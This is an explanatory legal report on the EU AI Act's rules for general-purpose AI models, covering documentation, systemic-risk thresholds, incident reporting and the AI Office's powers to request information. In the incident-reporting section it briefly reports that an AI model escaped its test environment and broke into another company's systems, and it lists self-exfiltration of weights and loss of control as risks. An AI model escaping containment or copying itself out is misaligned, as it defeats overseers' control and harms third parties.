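# The EU AI Office's powers to demand documents and model access from general-purpose AI providers

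## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot, with stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. Chapter V covers the large models on which many of those products are built. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce Chapter V by demanding documents from the companies that make the models, questioning them, testing the models and imposing fines. These powers also interest people who work on international agreements about AI. States that agreed to limit or control advanced AI would want to check whether the others were complying, which arms control specialists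 call verification, and the EU now has legal powers to obtain information from some of the companies concerned.

The version of the Act in force is the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. The amendments barely altered the core rules for models but changed who supervises the products built on them.

### Models, providers and the market

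The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. The duties in Chapter V apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream products, however it is released. The definition, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the head of the law) under which a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable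 numbers that training sets, and was trained with a large amount of data and self-supervision at scale. Large generative models are the typical case. A model that handles only text or only images can also qualify if that medium is flexible enough.

The provider is the person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not users pay. The Act also covers companies outside the EU, such as those in the United States or China, once they place a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a firm that adapts someone else's model can become a provider only if the modification is significant.

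Most of the duties therefore depend on placing the model on the market, which Article 3(9) defines as first making it available in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the usual ways of doing so: an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), a download, a cloud service, or integration into an application. A Californian company that opens its API to customers in Lyon has placed its model on the EU market even if all its servers are in Oregon.

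It is harder to tell when the Act applies to models used inside a company. When a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as placed on the market. The exception is a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exception. However, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before market release from the Act. The Commission still interprets certain duties as applying during that period if the provider intends to release the model, but how far they apply is disputed.

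### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission gives two examples, easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

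The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two routes by which a model enters this class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would pass that mark in a little under twelve days. In March 2025 the Commission put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros, relying on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

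Under the second route, the Commission can decide to designate a model of equivalent capability or impact, whatever its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, called a qualified alert. It considers criteria in Annex XIII, including the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. This route matters because training compute is only a proxy. A model trained with little compute can be very capable, and a model with ordinary capabilities can become dangerous if it is widely used.

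Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a provider above the threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses none. A provider that the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

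Applying the threshold depends on the provider's own report. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it learns that the model will. The second trigger is more useful to a supervisor because the Commission may be notified before training has finished. Companies allocate computing power long before a large training run, so they generally know the total in advance, while outsiders can only estimate it.

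### What providers must do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or to national authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the trained parameters), architecture and usage information public are exempt from the duties to document the model and to inform companies that build on it, unless the model carries systemic risk.

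Article 55 adds further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track, document and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack. The assessment covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission expects providers to address dangers including incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, loss of human control over models, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation of people and damage to their fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

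### Who enforces the rules

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties in Chapter V. A national authority may ask for a model's technical documentation, but it cannot bring its own enforcement case against a provider such as OpenAI or Mistral over the model. For AI systems, by contrast, national authorities generally enforce the Act on their own territory, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, oversees the EU's own institutions.

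The AI Office does this work within the Commission and is not a separate agency. Article 3(47), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and every reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. A decision by the AI Office is therefore legally a decision by the Commission, which also runs the EU's trade policy and proposes its legislation. This gives the Office weight but leaves it without the formal independence of, say, a central bank. The Omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources" for enforcement but gave no figure.

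Two other bodies advise the Commission. The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each member state. It used to assess codes of practice together with the AI Office, but under the Omnibus the Commission now assesses them alone, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Verdict reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel cannot order a company to do anything, but it can issue a qualified alert, which can prompt the Commission to designate a model.

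The Omnibus's larger change concerns AI systems. The AI Office already had a role where one provider had developed both the model and the system built on it. The new Article 75(1), printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Office exclusive competence over these systems, including where the two developers are separate companies in the same group. The Article also gives it competence over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. So if Google offers a chatbot on its own model, Gemini, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated German start-up builds a legal assistant on Gemini, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the assistant.

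For systems built on a provider's own model, four groups stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by law enforcement, border management and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute these exceptions to the specific supervision that already exists in some sectors. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's control can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

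This competence came with a set of powers for supervising AI systems. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the Union, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. It can also order a company to retain data. Its powers over models are set out elsewhere in the Act, chiefly in Article 91 (requests for information) and Article 92 (evaluations), and have their own conditions. Where one company makes both a chatbot and its underlying model, the AI Office has to know which of the two it is investigating before it can choose which powers to use.

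### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a company could interpret "adequate" cybersecurity or a "sufficiently detailed" summary in many ways. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts chaired the four working groups that drafted it, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

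Signing the Code is voluntary and brings limited legal benefit. To show that it meets its duties, a provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but adherence creates no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office may still find a signatory in breach. The Office can take adherence into account when it monitors a provider, and the Commission can count commitments under the Code in a company's favour when it sets a fine. The Act originally allowed the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the Union by implementing act, but the Omnibus removed that option on the grounds that codes have too little legal effect to need it. Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission expects them to report how they intend to do so.

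Most of the leading Western developers signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. The list of more than 180 organisations that appeared in August 2026 is for a different code, on the labelling of AI-generated content.

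### When the rules apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce its duties on model providers began to apply only on 2 August 2026. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated Article 113, shows that the article on fines for model providers did not start applying at the same time as Chapter V. During the first year, the Commission expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, though notification of models with systemic risk was already a legal obligation. The Omnibus, which took effect six days before the enforcement powers, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement against model providers.

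A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. In autumn 2026, for example, a model first released in September 2025 must already comply in full, while one first released in June 2025 has most of another year.

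## Documents providers must keep, and documents they must send unasked

Chapter V requires providers to write and keep certain documents, to produce them when the AI Office asks, and to send a smaller number to the Office unprompted. The Office therefore does not automatically receive everything that providers must document. For example, a provider must record a model's training compute in its technical documentation, but that documentation stays in the company's files until the Office formally requests it. If the model passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also notify the Commission, with enough information to show that the model meets this condition. The Office may never learn the figure for a model below the threshold.

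### The technical documentation

Article 53(1)(a), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to "draw up and keep up-to-date" this documentation, so they must have it even if no one asks for it.

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation. Section 1 applies to every provider required to keep the documentation, and Section 2 adds items for models with systemic risk. The Code's transparency chapter turns Section 1 into a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories can fill in the form or record the same information in another way. They must update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model reached the market.

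The form begins with basic facts such as the model's name, release date, licence, distribution channels and intended uses. A general description of the architecture is enough, with a recommended length of 20 words. The recommended length is 100 words for the key design specifications and 400 for the training process, including what the provider designed the model to optimise for.

The data fields cover the type of data and its origin, such as web crawling, user data, or private datasets obtained from third parties. The provider also describes how it selected and cleaned the data and what it did to detect illegal content and bias. The form does not require the data itself.

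The AI Office can obtain a figure for training compute to two significant digits. The figure is the provider's own estimate, and the European Commission lets providers choose their method. Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that are not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated them. The declared figure for a small model trained on a larger model's output can therefore leave out much of the compute behind that small model.

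The form also records training time, in calendar days and in hardware days, which allows a rough check on the declared compute. One of the form's examples is 200,000 days on Nvidia's H100 chip. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that would come to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a declared total of 2.4 × 10^25 would need explaining. But the provider supplies both numbers, so they could agree and still be false. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes ways of estimating compute from hardware and from parameters, and discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, declared or undeclared.

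Providers enter the energy used for training on the form in megawatt-hours. A provider that cannot estimate it, because a cloud or chip supplier holds critical information, may enter "N/A" but must state what information is missing. The AI Office then makes its own estimate from the compute figures. For everyday use of the model, providers report the computation needed for a benchmark task instead of energy, because the energy consumed in use depends on more than the model.

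Article 53(1)(a) includes evaluation results in the technical documentation of every model, but the form has no field for them. Annex XI covers them only in Section 2, which applies to models with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) implements that section by requiring signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. For other models, a signatory can complete the form without recording any test results.

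The amount of detail also depends on who is asking:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
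| Energy for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

Signatories give companies that build on a model the information intended for them without being asked, and must normally answer their further questions within 14 days. The AI Office is entitled to more detail but gets it only on request, so these companies may receive documentation before it does.

### What signatories send without a request

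The AI Office receives many more documents without asking for them when a model carries systemic risk and its provider has signed the safety and security chapter. Providers submit these documents through the secure platform EU SEND.

The notification comes first, and the law requires both signatories and non-signatories to send it within the two-week limit. The Commission expects companies to estimate their training compute before starting a large pre-training run.

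The Safety and Security Framework sets out the company's general policy for managing systemic risk, including measurable risk tiers, the safeguards each tier calls for, and when during development the company will run lighter tests. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has put a sample framework in the public domain.

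A signatory must finish approving the framework internally within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Office should therefore have the framework within about seven weeks of the day the signatory learns that its model will cross the threshold. The signatory must reassess the framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it.

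The Safety and Security Model Report covers one model or several closely related ones. It contains the company's detailed case for why the systemic risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that case would fail, and all relevant evaluation results. Each relevant evaluation comes with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The report also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the company has found a much more efficient way to spread training across several sites, that belongs in the report too, and it would interest anyone monitoring large training runs under an international agreement.

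The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The only permitted redactions are those that national security law requires, so an American company that tested its model on classified material might have to leave out some results. A signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report at once. The interim report must include the case for accepting the risks but not the full evaluation results, so the public could have the model for three weeks before the Office sees those results.

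Signatories must update the report when its conclusions no longer hold, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the six-month update in some cases, for example if the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. A deliberate change to a model, such as further training or new tools, can require an update before the changed version goes on the market.

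Serious incidents have a separate reporting timetable. Article 55 requires providers to report them "without undue delay", and the Code sets fixed periods for doing so. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems but not models, so it sets no reporting deadlines for models.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
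|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A signatory that discovered such a breach would have five days to report it.

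The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Near misses do not require their own report, but the signatory records them if it detects a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident.

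These deadlines work only if the provider monitors for incidents. A provider that runs its model behind an API can monitor use, while one that has published the weights may learn of an incident from news reports. The Code tries to compensate by having signatories review police and media reports, social media and incident databases.

### Outside evaluators

Almost everything in a model report comes from the company that wants to sell the model, with the main exception being the work of independent external evaluators. Signatories to the Code must have both their own staff and qualified external evaluators assess a model with systemic risk. The external evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially. The Code considers 20 business days adequate for testing most risks. Evaluators should also have suitable access, which can include versions of the model with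 the fewest safeguards.

This commitment has two exceptions. A signatory may go without outsiders if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, judged partly on benchmark scores. The signatory makes both judgements itself and must justify them in the model report.

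Signatories must send external evaluators' reports to the AI Office with the model report, so far as confidentiality allows. After release, they must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, again unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The company still selects these evaluators, whereas the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92 without the company's invitation.

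### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from writing the technical documentation. To qualify, a provider must use an open licence and publish the model's weights, and the Commission also expects it not to monetise access. The Commission reasons that openness already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. Openness does not reveal what data the provider used or how it respected copyright, so the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

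The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because published weights provide too little of the information the AI Office needs. Anyone can download the weights and run tests, but the weights do not show how much compute the developer used for training, what dangers it found or how it dealt with them. Publication also cannot be undone. The only commitment in the Code that lapses on publication is to protect the weights against theft, since anyone can already download them.

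### What the AI Office knows before it asks

When a signatory releases a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office should have the notification, the framework and the model report on release day, unless the company has used the 15-day delay. The Office will also have any outside evaluations and incident reports, along with samples from the company's tests. It will not have the complete test logs or the Model Documentation Form, which includes figures on hardware, energy and data. The European Commission intends to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and a missed deadline is easy to see. A signatory whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold has nothing to send. The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter item, but the more demanding reporting applies only to those with systemic-risk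 models.

If a company that has not signed releases the same model, the law still requires the notification, reports of serious incidents and the public summary of training content. The Commission also expects a report on how the company intends to comply, but that expectation rests on guidelines that are not legally binding, and Article 53 sets no date for the report. The AI Office would know that the model exists and that it is large, but it might know little about how the company tested it beyond what the company chose to publish. The Office could not tell from its own files whether the company had met its duties under Article 55.

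The hardest case is a provider that answers a request by saying it never wrote the document. If the request is for the technical documentation of a model that went on the market in September 2025, the provider is admitting a breach, because the duty to write it applied from the start. But the answer can also be lawful. An exempt open-source provider need not have written Annex XI documentation, and a non-signatory never promised a model report in the Code's format. Even signatories may wait for a request before compiling the records of some key decisions. The Commission also treats every version that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a product with a new name may descend from a model released before August 2025 and need no documentation until August 2027.

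The AI Office cannot tell whether a provider has kept the required documents until it requests them. It can tell when a signatory fails to send a model report, because the deadline passes without one arriving. For documents that providers only have to keep, the Office's best early warning may come from insiders. The whistleblower tool lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff anonymously submit reports in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. A company that builds on a model and suspects that its provider has broken the rules can complain under Article 89(2), but it has to identify itself.

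## Requests for information: what may be asked and what must be answered

Article 91 allows the AI Office to demand documents from providers' files and to send providers written questions. The Office does not need to suspect a breach first. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, confirms that the Office does not need to open formal proceedings either. It can therefore use requests for routine checks as well as for investigations.

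### What the Office may ask for

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55. It may also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

Providers should already have the documentation, which includes the technical documentation, the copyright policy and, for models with systemic risk, the records of evaluations and incidents. Grammatically, the necessity condition applies only to the additional information, so the Office can ask for the documentation without explaining why it needs it. EU law requires all official action to be proportionate, but a provider would struggle to argue that sending documents it must keep ready anyway is too great a burden.

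Additional information covers answers the company has to write, figures it has to look up and documents it produced for its own purposes, such as an internal security audit. The volume could be large. The law firm Orrick (2024) points out that the Commission has a similar power in competition cases, where a request can bring in hundreds of thousands of documents. In those cases the Commission is especially interested in drafts, because it believes they reveal a company's true intentions. An early draft of a safety framework that set a stricter limit than the final version would interest the AI Office for the same reason.

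It is less clear whether the Office can make a company do new work. Counting the people who have access to a model's weights is surely supplying information. Running a new experiment seems different, because the company would be creating information rather than supplying it, and Article 92 already lets the Office run its own tests on a model. No court has ruled on this question.

The necessity test covers compliance with the whole Act, not only Articles 53 and 55. If a model was supposedly trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Office could therefore ask its developer for the compute figure and how it was calculated, to check whether the company should have notified the Commission. It could also ask an open-source provider to show that it qualifies for the exemption from technical documentation.

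Each question the AI Office asks must relate to a duty in the AI Act. Questions about protecting model weights from theft would serve no purpose if the provider had already published the weights. The Office also could not ask a question only to check compliance with an international agreement, unless the Act imposed the same duty. A signatory to the Code of Practice could object to a question that its model report already answers, though the Office could still ask for a correction or an update.

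Article 91 applies only to the provider, so the Office cannot use it to question the cloud company that hosted a training run or an engineer who has left. Orrick notes that the Commission has no direct power under the Act to interview people, take statements or inspect premises, except where it acts as a market surveillance authority for AI systems. For models, the Office mostly has to check what a provider writes against other documents, whistleblower reports and its own tests.

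### How a request comes about

Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider, but the provider has no right to one. A dialogue can help both sides, since officials who know which documents exist and what the company calls them can ask for less. The company still has reason to be careful about what it tells them. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", and the wording is not clearly limited to replies to formal requests.

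In late August 2026 the Office sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal compliance talks, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq.

The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The panel must substantiate its case, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, such as warning of systemic risks or helping to develop evaluation methods. The panel could therefore seek information unrelated to whether the provider is breaking the rules. The Commission still decides whether to send the request. A separate provision in the panel's rules of procedure covers these cases, and is reproduced in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*. National market surveillance authorities can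 also ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work.

Under the Commission's guidelines, as described in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), companies that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests from the Office and will have to supply more detail, while signatories will receive increased trust.

The Office may need to request more information from providers that have not signed the Code of Practice, mainly because it has less on file about them. A signatory with a systemic-risk model has already sent the Office its safety framework and model report, and the Code gives officials a standard for assessing them. If a company that refused to sign, such as Meta, releases a similar model, officials must first find out what safeguards it uses and then decide whether they are adequate. Article 91 makes no distinction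 between signatories and other providers, but more information is "necessary" when the Office starts with less.

This advantage of signing shrinks for models below the systemic-risk threshold, because the Office has to request the technical documentation from signatories and non-signatories alike. Signatories can still receive requests, and a non-signatory can reduce the number of questions by volunteering a detailed account of its measures.

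### What a request must state and who answers it

Under Article 91(4), the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline for the reply and mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It does not have to name a suspected breach or tell the provider how to challenge the request in court.

The Act sets no minimum period for replying to an Article 91 request. Neither does the implementing regulation, which covers only evaluations and the proceedings that can lead to a fine. Providers get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings in those proceedings, but a provider that receives an Article 91 request can only argue that its deadline is unreasonable.

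The provider or its representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, the people authorised by law or by its statutes to represent it must supply it. Lawyers may reply on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission can reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

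### Whether a provider must answer

EU competition law has two kinds of request for information. A company does not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer, and it can challenge the decision in court. The Digital Services Act uses the same two kinds.

The first letters under Article 91 were titled "Simple request for information", according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A reader who knows competition law could easily conclude that a reply is optional. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used a similar phrase when he explained why the Commission was not naming the recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* gives it in Italian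 as "semplici richieste di informazioni", which can mean either the legal category or "merely requests for information".

*Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the AI Act itself now has both kinds of request, but only for AI systems. *Article 75c* on the same site sets out the penalties. The table compares these with a request about a model.

| | Model: Article 91 request | AI system: simple request | AI system: request by decision |
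|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Disputed | No, and the AI Office must say so in the request | Yes |
| Fine for not answering | Yes, under Article 101(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Fine for a misleading answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily penalties until the company answers | No express power | No | Yes |
| Request must mention court review | No | No | Yes |

The argument that providers may decline a request for information starts with Article 91(4). It requires the Commission to warn a provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for failing to answer. The Digital Services Act sets almost the same requirements for the contents of simple requests, which platforms need not answer. Article 91(5) does state that the provider "shall supply" the information, but this may not create a duty to answer. Competition law uses nearly identical words to settle who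 answers for a company, and they apply to simple requests as well. The implementing regulation also provides that the Commission demands access to a model by decision, whereas Article 91 never mentions a decision.

Article 101(1)(b) is stronger evidence for the opposite reading, that providers must answer an Article 91 request. It allows fines for failing to comply with such a request and, separately, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If answers were voluntary, the first ground would apply to almost nothing, and EU courts generally avoid readings that leave a provision without effect.

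The 2026 amendments support the conclusion that providers must answer Article 91 requests. Member states exempted providers of AI systems from answering simple requests during the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Legislators wrote that exemption into Article 75a but not into Article 91. This is weaker evidence than the wording of Article 101, since the negotiators may not have been thinking about models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August 2026. The Mondaq briefing also describes Article 91 requests as legally binding.

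A provider should therefore treat an answer as compulsory. The title of the letters could still matter if the Commission tried to fine a company for ignoring one, because the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company could argue that the Commission had given the letter the name of a voluntary request. That argument would fail if the Commission had sent a reminder explaining that a reply was required, unless it had expressly told the company that it was free not to reply.

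The choice of form also affects access to the courts. Companies can ask the EU courts to annul measures that have binding legal effects, so a provider ought to be able to challenge an Article 91 request if it is obliged to answer. But the courts have not yet ruled on this, and they might dismiss a challenge as premature because the request is called "simple". The provider would then have to refuse to answer, wait for a fine and contest that, which is a riskier way to find out whether a question was lawful.

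### Limits a provider could plead

Article 91 gives providers few grounds for resisting a request beyond the necessity test. Companies will probably turn to the limits that the EU courts have placed on information requests in competition cases. Most of these limits rest on general principles of EU law.

The duty to give reasons probably carries over from competition law to Article 91, though in a weaker form. In *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision requiring a cement producer to answer a very long and varied questionnaire in a cartel investigation. The Commission had described the suspected infringement so vaguely that the company could not tell whether the information was necessary, and the Court could not check. Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect an infringement, so a provider cannot demand a description of one, but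 it can reasonably demand to know which duty the Commission is checking. The Court also expected more precision in *HeidelbergCement* because the Commission had been investigating for more than two years, so it would probably accept shorter reasons in a first letter to a provider.

A provider might invoke the right not to incriminate itself. In *Orkem* (374/87, 1989), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not compel a company to give answers that amount to admitting one. The Court derived this rule from the rights of the defence, so it should apply under the AI Act, which also lets the Commission impose large fines.

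The privilege against self-incrimination would give a provider limited protection. The AI Office can ask when a company discovered a break-in and what it did next, and it can demand the incident log. It probably could not compel an answer to a question such as "Why did you fail to provide adequate cybersecurity?", which presumes a violation. A request to explain how the company meets its duties under Article 55 is a harder case, because a truthful reply might reveal a breach of those duties. A court would probably allow the question, since the Act requires providers to document and demonstrate compliance.

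Legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' advice confidential, should also apply, because the Court recognised it in *AM & S* (1982) as a principle common to the legal systems of the member states. Orrick explains that the privilege covers communications with external lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area and extends beyond advice on defending a case. The Court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that it does not cover communications with in-house lawyers.

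US companies often commission reports on security incidents through outside counsel so that US privilege will protect them, but a report that a Californian developer commissioned through a San Francisco firm could lack protection in Brussels. Wrongly claiming privilege is also risky, since the Commission can fine a company for doing so in competition cases.

*Meta Platforms Ireland* (T-451/20, 2023) is the most useful case on sweeping document searches, and it mostly favours the Commission. The Commission had ordered Facebook to hand over documents from selected employees that contained certain search terms. Facebook objected that terms as ordinary as "big question" would bring in a mass of irrelevant and private material. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected the challenge. By then the Commission had agreed to examine sensitive personal documents in a separate virtual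 data room before adding any to its file. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice, whose rulings take precedence.

A provider could still distinguish its case from the Meta investigation, where the judges could test each search term against a suspected infringement. In a routine check, the AI Office has no suspected infringement to test the terms against, so it would be harder to show that thousands of emails were necessary. Article 91 refers to documentation and information and does not expressly provide for searches of employees' messages, but the phrase "any additional information" is wide enough to include them. The provider's best argument would therefore be that the emails are not necessary.

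### A request about stolen weights

Suppose a company placed a model with systemic risk, Model M, on the EU market on 3 November 2025 and has kept its weights private. The AI Office wants to know how well the company protects the weights from theft, which falls under the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d). A lawful request could read as follows.

| Required element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 91(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
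| Purpose | To assess whether the provider has protected the weights of Model M against theft since 3 November 2025, as Article 55(1)(d) requires |
| Information required | (1) The documents describing the security measures for the weights in force on 1 September 2026. (2) The number of employees, contractors and automated accounts able to copy the unencrypted weights on that date. (3) Reports of all tests of those measures since release, and a list of the weaknesses since corrected. (4) The date and circumstances of any known or suspected unauthorised access to the weights since release |
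| Period | 20 working days from receipt. The provider may refer to documents that it has already sent to the AI Office |
| Fines | Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or fails to comply with this request |

The first item mainly calls for existing documentation. The others call for additional information that is clearly connected to the purpose of the request. If 2,000 people can copy the weights, that alone suggests a security weakness. The Office asks for the number of people because it does not need their names at this stage. In the fourth item, it asks for facts and not for an admission that the company's security was inadequate, which keeps the item within the limits set by *Orkem*. The warning about failing to comply goes beyond what Article 91(4) requires, but it makes clear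 that the company has to answer.

Suppose the request is the same except that its stated purpose is only "to assess compliance with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689". This kind of defect mattered in *HeidelbergCement*. The Act contains dozens of duties, so the company would have to guess which one the Office was checking. Neither the company nor a court could properly judge whether the Office needed, say, the full reports of every security test.

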